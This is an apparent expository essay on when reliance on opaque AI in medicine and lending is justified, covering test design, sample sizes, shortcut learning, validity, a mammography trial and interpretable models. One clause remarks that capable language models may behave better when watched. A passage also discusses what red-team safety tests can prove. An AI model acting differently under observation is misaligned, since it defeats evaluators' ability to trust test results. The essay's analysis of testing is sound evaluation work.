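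### Doctors who combine advice with their own knowledge

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an accurate model may still fail to help patients, because doctors decide what to do with its output. Experts are especially likely to reject an algorithm's advice in their own field. They are also more likely to reject it if they have seen the algorithm make a mistake or if the algorithm seems opaque.

Suppose that 100 patients have a bleed that their doctors would miss without help. An opaque model flags 90 of them, and a simpler model flags 80. If doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 95% of the simpler model's, then 72 patients get treatment with the opaque model and 76 with the simpler one. The less accurate model does more good. But if doctors came to act on 85% of the opaque model's correct alerts, it would pull slightly ahead, so training might be enough to reverse the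 result. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm from false alarms.)

Explanations can also help doctors combine a model's estimate with what they know about a patient, which is a better reason for wanting them than distrust. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of bleeding at 5%, and the doctor knows the patient takes a blood thinner. The doctor can't tell from the 5% whether the model already took the drug into account. If it did, raising the estimate would count the drug twice, but if it didn't, leaving the estimate alone would ignore a serious danger. A published list of the model's inputs would help, though it wouldn't show how much weight the model gave the drug.

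In a well-known case described by Durán, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern was real, since hospitals gave these patients more intensive care and fewer of them died. But a doctor who took "low risk" to mean "needs less care" could have sent them home. Testing the network against past records would not have revealed this danger, because the patients in those records had received the extra care.

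Defenders of testing can reply that the network predicted who would die given the usual treatment, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needed treatment, which is what the doctors wanted to know. They are right, so the failure was one of validity. But someone has to notice this mismatch before patients are harmed, and one of the easier ways is to see that the model associates asthma with a lower risk of death.

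Another reply is to test the doctor and the model together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts complementarity as one more indicator of reliability. Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Schmidt and Blatt similarly want to assess the whole process that leads to a person's belief. They point out that a robot's display reading "door, 100%" might convince a novice completely, while someone who knew the system's limits would stay cautious. The same output could then be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for the other.

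The breast screening trial tested such a combination of person and AI. Trials that follow patients for longer can show whether better detection leads to better health, which is what Hatherley and colleagues want to know. They accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits to medicine and object only to always putting accuracy first. Like London, they oppose blanket rules, but they disagree with him about who must produce the evidence. London puts the burden on people who prefer the simpler model, while Hatherley and colleagues want proof that extra accuracy benefits patients. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, in which case some hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

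### Reasons owed to a person

So far the question has been whether the person using a system is justified in relying on it. The person affected by the decision may have a different complaint. Alice, the applicant in the earlier example, had an estimated 11% risk of default, and the bank refused anyone above 8%. Even if the estimate is perfectly accurate and the bank's policy is sensible, 89 of every 100 applicants refused at her level of risk would have repaid.

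Evidence that the model is accurate doesn't show Alice whether the bank had the right figure for her income, or what she could change before applying again. She might reasonably want to know both, even if the refusal was correct by the bank's own standards.

Durán and Jongsma accept part of this objection. They hold that a reliable system can justify a doctor in believing a result, but that the doctor needs further reasons to act on it. Their example is an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Neither the prediction nor an explanation of it can settle which course to take. Durán and Jongsma argue that patients and families need a conversation about the options and their risks, which a doctor can have without being able to explain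 the algorithm.

This works fairly well in medicine, where people deliberate after the system gives its output, but badly for Alice, because once the bank has set its cut-off, the model's output decides her case without further deliberation. Good performance might justify the bank in believing the 11% figure, but it doesn't settle what the bank owes her. Her legal entitlements depend on the country and the type of decision.

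However, people don't always put reasons first. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This is understandable, since a patient and a hospital usually both want the right diagnosis, whereas an applicant and a bank may want different things.

### Whether AI faces a stricter standard than people

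Human decision-makers, such as loan officers and doctors, are also opaque. In 2019 John Zerilli and co-authors argued against holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than humans. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations and processing logic" and often hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer who tells Alice that her income was too low may sincerely believe it, even if something else influenced the decision. A bank that accepts such reasons from its staff needs an argument for demanding more from a model.

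In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for transparency and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. The uses they consider include self-driving vehicles.

There are at least two practical reasons to agree with them. One is scale, since a loan officer with a mistaken belief about self-employed people affects only the applications that officer handles, while a model with the same fault affects every application the lender receives. The other is that people have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong. A manager can guess that a tired radiologist will miss small things, but it's much harder to guess that an image classifier will call a husky a wolf because there is snow in the background, an error Durán describes.

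But models are also easier to examine than people in some ways. A tester can give a model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's age, and compare the results, whereas a loan officer would probably notice the duplicate. The tester can repeat this thousands of times, and neither boredom nor being watched will affect the model's decisions, though very capable language models may behave better when watched.

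The double standard therefore seems reasonable for information about how a system fails, at least where one fault could affect many people. It is harder to defend for accuracy. A hospital that rejects a model because nobody can explain it, but keeps using human readers whose error rate nobody has measured, hasn't made its patients safer. It should measure the error rates of the model and the readers on the same cases before it decides.

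### Checking each output instead of trusting the process

Reliabilism is meant for cases where people have to accept an output because of the process behind it. When they can check the output itself, the process matters much less. A person who receives a completed sudoku from a stranger can check it without knowing how the stranger solved it or whether the stranger usually gets sudokus right.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges always connects any two corners of a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape, even in many dimensions. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, described the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

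The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs. The statement and the proof are written in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier steps or from accepted axioms. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or how many attempts failed before it. Nobody needs to understand the AI system, or even the proof, to know that the conjecture is false.

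Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. This is the question of validity again. People must also trust Lean, so the chain of support that Durán and Formanek describe remains, but it is much shorter because the part of Lean that does the final checking is a small program that experts can read.

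Few decisions in banks or hospitals allow a check like this. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only after making the loan. A pharmacist can confirm that a chemotherapy dose is within the safe range, but not that it is the best dose for that patient. A radiologist can recheck the part of a scan that a model marked, which may catch a false alarm. To catch a bleed that the model missed, the radiologist would have to read the whole scan, which would use up the time the model was supposed to save.

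An organisation can therefore divide its system's outputs according to how well staff can check them. Where a check is easy and conclusive, the organisation can rely on it and worry less about how the system works. Where staff can catch only some kinds of error, it needs evidence that the system rarely makes the others. It should also find out whether staff carry out the checks, since people who have seen a system get hundreds of cases right may stop looking closely.

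Even a conclusive check doesn't provide everything people want from a result. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that require every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A correct proof establishes that a statement is true, but researchers also want to know which idea made the proof work and where else they could use that idea. Authors may still submit a proof that AI found, as long as one of them can explain it in the video.

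## Testing reliability without seeing inside the system

Staff at a bank or hospital can't check most of an opaque system's outputs one by one, so the evidence for relying on it has to come from testing it on cases with known answers. The strength of that evidence depends on which cases the testers chose, how many they used and what the "known answers" recorded.

A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down the claim and the conditions of use.
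2. Choose test cases that match those conditions, and enough of them.
3. Count errors by type and by group of people.
4. Repeat the test under changed conditions.
5. Run a trial with the staff who will use the system, in their normal work.
6. Keep measuring after launch.

The first four steps mostly use existing records, so they can rule out a bad system before anyone pays for a trial.

### Writing down the claim

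"The model is 95% accurate" is too vague to test. The lender from the earlier example could instead write: "For personal loans under £15,000 made in the two years after launch, the share of borrowers who default within 24 months will be within one percentage point of the model's prediction in each risk band." Results could prove this claim wrong, and staff can tell when an application falls outside its scope.

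The wording also determines how large the test must be. If the model predicts that 6% of the loans in a band will default, the lender needs about 2,200 loans in that band to make it unlikely that chance alone would move the observed default rate by more than one percentage point.

NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its framework, advises organisations to set acceptable limits for a system's performance and to record how the test conditions differ from those in which the system will be used. The limits are best set before anyone sees the results, because someone who already knows that the model was off by 1.4 points can easily persuade themselves that an error of 1.5 was always acceptable.

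### Choosing cases that match the use

When ordinary software gets a case wrong, a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it. A neural network has no such line, and it will always get some cases wrong. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that testers can therefore judge such systems only statistically, using cases in the same proportions as in real use.

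Wiesbrock's example is a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so accuracy on randomly chosen German cats and dogs would be 90.7%. If the contract required 90%, one tester would pass the system and the other would fail it, though both had measured correctly. Either could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for cats and dogs to match the German ratio.

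A representative sample will contain few of the rare cases that worry people most. If one scan in 1,000 shows a particular kind of bleed, a representative sample of 2,000 scans will include about two that show it. Testers should collect extra examples of such cases, report those results separately, and weight them in the overall figure by how often the cases occur in practice.

The cases must also be new to the system. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model that screens photographs of the eye for 15 diseases. The developers first divided the photographs at random between training and testing, so some patients had photographs in both sets. Much of the model's measured performance came from recognising those patients. When the developers kept each patient's photographs in a single set, the average area under the curve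 fell only from 0.976 to 0.934, but the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623.

In a first test at a clinic, the same model got 64.7% of 68 cases right. Healthy eyes made up 51% of those cases but about 21% of the original test photographs, and the developers think this mismatch also lowered the score. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 75%. Even 75% is far below what a buyer would have expected from the internal figures.

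### How many cases are enough

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance is even smaller at higher failure rates, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

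Much rarer failures require much larger tests, and so does any failure during the test:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

Testing to a lower level of confidence takes fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on software that learns to act by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence.

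Many good systems will also fail a test of the minimum size. A system that fails once in 200 cases has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without a failure. The organisation should plan a larger test that allows for a few failures, and decide in advance when to stop. *CORE-RL* suggests adding cases only while a pass still looks possible, which saves money. But a tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first pass gives the system several chances to pass by luck, and the calculation needs to allow for this.

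The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred scans from 30 patients provide much less evidence than 300 scans from different patients, because a system that misreads one of a patient's scans will probably misread the others.

When failures are very rare, a test that finds none may hardly change what a reasonable person should believe about how often they occur. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a safety test of 520 prompts put to a language model. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the model produces harmful output once in 100 prompts or once in 200. If all 520 outputs are harmless, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 43%.

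Kaur points out that a test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones can be more informative than a larger test. If 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones fail a test, passing it lowers the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them in the one-in-1,000 case. These rates are invented, and measuring them for a real test would require a collection of systems already known to be safe or unsafe. For most rare failures, nobody has such a collection.

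### Counting errors by type and by group

A single accuracy figure can describe very different systems. Suppose 500 of 10,000 head scans show a bleed. A system that never raises an alarm is wrong in 500 cases, so its error rate is 5% even though it misses every bleed. A system that misses 50 bleeds and raises 450 false alarms also has a 5% error rate, but it could be very useful. Testers should report missed bleeds and false alarms separately, and the hospital should decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more bleed.

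The natural check for a credit model is to compare its predicted risks with actual outcomes. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers an 11% risk of default, about 110 of them should default. Chance could explain any number from about 90 to 130, but 180 defaults would mean the model underestimates the risk.

Averages can also hide a group of people for whom the system works badly. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and 24 of those errors fall among the 200 cases from one group. The error rate is 12% for that group and 4.9% for everyone else. The group is so small that its errors barely raise the overall rate, which is 5%.

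With only 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 12% error rate runs from roughly 8% to 17%, which is still clearly worse than 5%. To estimate the group's error rate to within two percentage points, the testers would need about 1,000 cases from it. A representative sample of 10,000 contains only 200, so they would have to seek out about 800 more.

Testers who check enough groups will also find some bad results by chance alone. If a system had a true error rate of 5% in each of 40 groups of 200 cases, one or two groups would probably show a rate of 8% or more, but a rate of 12% would almost never occur. Testers should therefore choose the most important groups beforehand and treat a surprising result in any other group as a reason to gather more cases.

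### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A system can get the right answers by using a clue that will not be there later, which researchers call shortcut learning. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several examples from medical imaging, including models that detected a collapsed lung by spotting a chest drain. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that depends on them will do better with patients who have already been diagnosed than with those who still need a diagnosis.

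In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. A network trained on both sets had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

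Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the two-hospital test. Another network could identify the hospital from an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

The drop in Indiana could have had other causes, and only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, which makes the 0.815 imprecise. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on images from the two training hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the network improved on the training hospitals' images but not on Indiana's. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, and the researchers obtained it by changing the training data and measuring the network's performance, without interpreting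 its weights.

Newer and far more capable models haven't ended the problem, partly because the tests contain clues to the answers. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading late-2025 models on questions about images but left out the images. On six widely used tests, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described the missing pictures in confident detail. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without receiving any X-rays, it beat all the leading models on new questions from the same collection, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital that chose a system by its score on that test could have bought one that can't read X-rays.

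This check is easy to repeat on almost any system. Testers remove the part of the input that ought to matter and see whether performance collapses. If it doesn't, the answers depend on something else. Testers can also vary a suspected clue while keeping everything else the same, for example by covering the chest drain in an image. This only works for clues that somebody has thought of, whereas a test at a new site can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

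Testing a system at new sites matters even when nobody suspects that it relies on a shortcut. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies and found lower performance on outside data in all of them. In one study, false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 healthy patients when the system was tested on an older group of trauma patients. In another, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. Because the drop varies so much, a hospital can't skip local testing and just subtract a few points from the supplier's figures.

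Similarly, if the lender's developers trained the model on loans from good years, they can test it on loans made just before a recession. NIST also recommends stress-testing a system beyond its known limits to find out whether it fails safely. A credit model might fail safely by passing an unfamiliar kind of application to a loan officer instead of giving it a confident score.

### Wrong labels and missing outcomes

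Every test so far depends on the records containing the right answers, which they sometimes don't. Health systems have used algorithms that predict the cost of a patient's care to find the patients who most need help, but cost also depends on whether people can get care. *Toward universal representations of the living* notes that patients from marginalised groups may be sicker than others with the same risk score. Such an algorithm could score perfectly when tested against the cost records and still direct help to the wrong people.

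An organisation can also lack outcomes for everyone it turned away, as the lender does. Suppose the new model would keep 32,000 of the lender's 36,000 borrowers and replace the other 4,000 with people the scorecard refused. Of the 32,000, 1,600 defaulted. The lender has no repayment records for the 4,000 newcomers, so from the data alone, total defaults could be anywhere from 1,600 (4.4% of all loans) to 5,600 (15.6%).

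Of the 4,000 borrowers the model would drop, 560 (14%) defaulted. The model therefore reduces defaults only if the newcomers default at a lower rate. It was trained on people the scorecard had accepted, and the newcomers differ from those people at least in the ways that led the scorecard to refuse them. The developers may predict a default rate of 8% for the newcomers, but more data about past borrowers would not show whether that prediction is right.

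The lender could find out by approving a random 1,000 of the newcomers. If 80 of them defaulted, the confidence interval for the group's default rate would be about 6% to 10%, well below 14%. The pilot would take two years, and the lender would lose money on some of the loans. It could also harm borrowers who can't repay, so the loans should be small. A cheaper option is to look at refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but other lenders will have picked the better risks among them.

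### Three kinds of validity

The problems above have different remedies, and more accuracy won't fix most of them. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, sort them by three kinds of validity, which NIST also lists:

- **Construct validity** is about whether the system assesses what people say it assesses. Using cost of care to measure need fails here.
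- **Internal validity** is about whether the evidence supports the asserted relationship within the setting studied. The pneumonia network's result at its own hospitals fails here, because part of it came from recognising the hospital.
- **External validity** is about whether the evidence also holds for the people, places and times in which the organisation will use the system. The lender's records don't yet establish it for the newcomers.

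In causal research, "internal validity" usually means that one thing really caused another. Mukundan and colleagues use it more broadly, since a useful predictor doesn't have to be a cause. A fever doesn't cause an infection, but it can help a doctor diagnose one.

They illustrate construct validity with an employer whose model predicts which applicants will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. The model may predict staying very well, but people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers, so the score doesn't measure diligence. Accurate predictions also don't show that rejecting low scorers would improve recruitment. The employer needs separate evidence for each claim. By contrast, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina has a clearly defined target with visible signs, and specialists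 can provide the correct answers.

More data of the same kind can't always show which explanation of an accurate prediction is correct. If a city records 100 cases of a disease, there might have been 1,000 infections of which doctors detected 10%, or 200 of which they detected half. A model could forecast recorded cases perfectly in either situation. Someone would have to test a random sample of residents to find out which was true. This also limits what transparency can achieve, since publishing the model's whole calculation would not show how many people had been infected.

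Missing information can distort an interpretation in a similar way. Suppose each extra point on an entrance test raises a student's university grade by 0.5 points, and each step up in school quality raises it by 0.4. Suppose also that school quality rises by half a step, on average, with each point on the test. A model fitted only to test scores will estimate the effect of each test point as 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Its predictions may be good, but a university that treats the score as a measure of ability will underrate students from low-quality schools.

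### A trial in the real workflow

Tests on past records can't show what happens when people act on a system's outputs. A hospital can first run the system alongside its normal work without showing staff the outputs. This shows how well the system performs on current patients without affecting their care. To learn whether the system helps patients, the hospital needs a trial in which staff use it.

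The Swedish breast screening trial, whose early results appeared in the discussion of medicines, is now complete. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

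The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This was a good choice because a count of detected cancers would not include those that screening missed. The researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the standard rate. The figures for cancers found at screening come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

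| Result | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI support passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes ratios above 1. Interval cancers are rare (about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other), so the estimate was still this uncertain with more than 100,000 participants. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%, so a result that was no worse would still have been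 valuable.

The higher sensitivity is encouraging but needs careful interpretation. Adding the first two rows gives about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so AI support probably found some that would otherwise have been found later or never caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier may save a woman's life, but treating one that would never have caused harm injures her without any benefit. Only longer follow-up could show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

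The trial tested a combination of software, radiologists and reading rules, so its results are evidence about that combination, not about the software alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other large studies, one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and one in Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan. The review calculates a combined result for all three but advises against using it, because the studies asked different questions. A Korean hospital would learn more from the Korean study than from the larger Swedish one.

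Mukundan and colleagues describe other limits that apply to any randomised trial. Random assignment allows researchers to attribute a difference to the system, but it doesn't show whether they measured the right thing. For example, a trial showing that AI-written summaries save doctors time would not be evidence that the summaries are safe. Williams and colleagues examined 100 emergency-visit summaries written by an older model, GPT-4, and found invented content in 42% and important omissions in 47%. An average benefit also doesn't show that the system was right about any particular patient.

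How well a system works can depend heavily on its users, and tests on stored cases don't reveal this. In a study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those who had help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual sources, even though the models did well when tested alone. Some participants left out important information, and some didn't follow good advice.

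### Keeping the evidence up to date

Trial evidence can become outdated when the supplier releases an update. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. Version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 1.7 gave it to 87.1%. The update appears to improve the software, but it would also change how the clinic works, because under the trial's rules the score decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan. The trial did not test that new arrangement.

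After launch, the organisation should compare new results with the original test figures as outcomes become known, using limits it set when it approved the system. Outcomes may take two years to become known for scans, and even longer for loans. In the meantime, staff can check whether the inputs have changed, for example whether the lender is receiving more applications from self-employed people. They should also keep track of who gets turned away, because if the model's decisions determine whose outcomes the lender sees, later training data will have the same gap as the original records.

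Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case to hold all this evidence. It states the claim that will support a decision, explains what the labels mean and whose outcomes are missing, deals with rival explanations, and justifies applying the evidence to the people and workflow in question. It also sets limits on use, names who must answer a challenge, and lists the changes that require fresh validation. An assessor can reach one of four findings, each with its own response:

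| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it before relying on it |
| The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak | Get better evidence, narrow the use or hold back |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with restrictions and monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use, investigate and reconsider past decisions |

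The lender's model would probably get a mixed result. The records may support limited use of the model for borrowers like those the lender already accepts, but the evidence is too weak for the 4,000 newcomers, so the lender should run the pilot first. If a manager started describing low scorers as irresponsible, the lender should withdraw that description at once, because nobody has tested it.

The Validity Case is still a proposal. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether different assessors would reach the same findings, or whether using it would improve decisions. They set no general accuracy threshold, because the evidence required depends on how serious and reversible the errors are. An assessor could still be too lenient, but would have to state in writing which claim the evidence supports and for whom, so a later reviewer would have a specific claim to dispute.

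## Obtaining explanations and checking that they are true

A system can pass a test for the wrong reasons, as the chest X-ray network did when it recognised the hospital. An organisation that wants to know a system's reasons has two options. It can use an *inherently interpretable model*, such as the lender's scorecard, which is simple enough that its own computation serves as the explanation. Or it can keep an opaque model and use a separate method to produce *post hoc explanations* after the output.

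The two routes differ in *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed. A scorecard's explanation is always faithful, because the points the loan officer reads are the ones that produced the score. A post hoc explanation may not be faithful, so someone has to check it.

### The argument for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of the paper's reasons is that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, it would be a readable model that could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

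An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores of a model that does not.

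Rudin's argument that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, mentioned earlier, is strongest for data that consist of meaningful facts such as income or past arrests. One example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that derives short lists of rules from data. Using records from Broward County, Florida, it produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

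- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be included.

The three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one mistake. Matching COMPAS doesn't show that either model is accurate enough to use in decisions about someone's liberty. But a defendant can see from the rules that being a young man counts against him, and can dispute it.

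### How much accuracy an interpretable model loses

Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting quantities, but the ranking wasn't stable for sorting cases into two classes, such as "will default" and "will repay". A lender that gets a poor result from one interpretable method should therefore try several others before concluding that interpretable models are poor at the task.

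Billa and colleagues compared these methods only with each other, so their results can't show how much an opaque model would add. However, they report that an earlier comparison by Kruschel and co-authors found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports more mixed results for a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, so those models had been losing some accuracy. It matched XGBoost, a widely used opaque method, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. A buyer should still check what "interpretable" means for such a network, for example by giving loan officers ten applications and the model's documentation and seeing whether they can predict the model's decisions.

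All of this concerns data in tables. Opaque models are harder to replace when the data are images or genetic sequences. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warn that insisting on interpretable models for such data would mean giving up deep learning and any benefits it brings. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into these models without losing accuracy.

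Rudin proposes two rules for governments. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

An organisation can adopt the weaker rule without waiting for a government. Suppose the lender finds that its opaque model would reduce defaults to 5.0%, and the best interpretable model would reduce them to 5.1%. On 36,000 loans a year, the difference is 36 defaults. The lender can compare the cost of those defaults with the cost of producing and checking explanations for every refusal. It should also allow for the extra work of building a good interpretable model, which Rudin admits can take considerable expertise.

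### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known case for readable models is the pneumonia study mentioned earlier, in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers found the problem.

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project had also tried a method that produced written rules. One rule was that asthma lowered the risk of death, a pattern that arose because asthma patients received extra care.

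The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home. The project therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

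Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up the results. They also included ten pairs of features, shown as heat maps. A doctor could inspect all 56 parts of the model one at a time.

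| Model | Readable? | Area under the curve, pneumonia deaths | Area under the curve, hospital readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model matched or beat the opaque ones. It showed the asthma pattern again and, as the researchers had suspected, other problems in the data. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rules from the 1990s had revealed nothing about chest pain or heart disease.

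Accuracy scores on past records could not have exposed these patterns, and correcting them may lower a model's score. Whether they need correcting depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The model was readable but still learned a dangerous pattern. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to look at the curve and spot the error. Doctors can redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk, but they have to judge how far to raise it, because records of patients who received intensive care can't show this.

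### Shapley values

Organisations that keep an opaque model often explain it with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and an average prediction among the model's input features. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt. For one applicant it predicts a 20% risk of default. SHAP needs to know what the model would predict with less information:

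- With no information about the applicant, the prediction is 6%, the average for all borrowers.
- With only the applicant's income, it is 10%.
- With only the applicant's debt, it is 12%.
- With both, it is 20%.

The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the prediction.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
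| Income, then debt | 6% to 10%: 4 points | 10% to 20%: 10 points |
| Debt, then income | 12% to 20%: 8 points | 6% to 12%: 6 points |
| Average | 6 points | 8 points |

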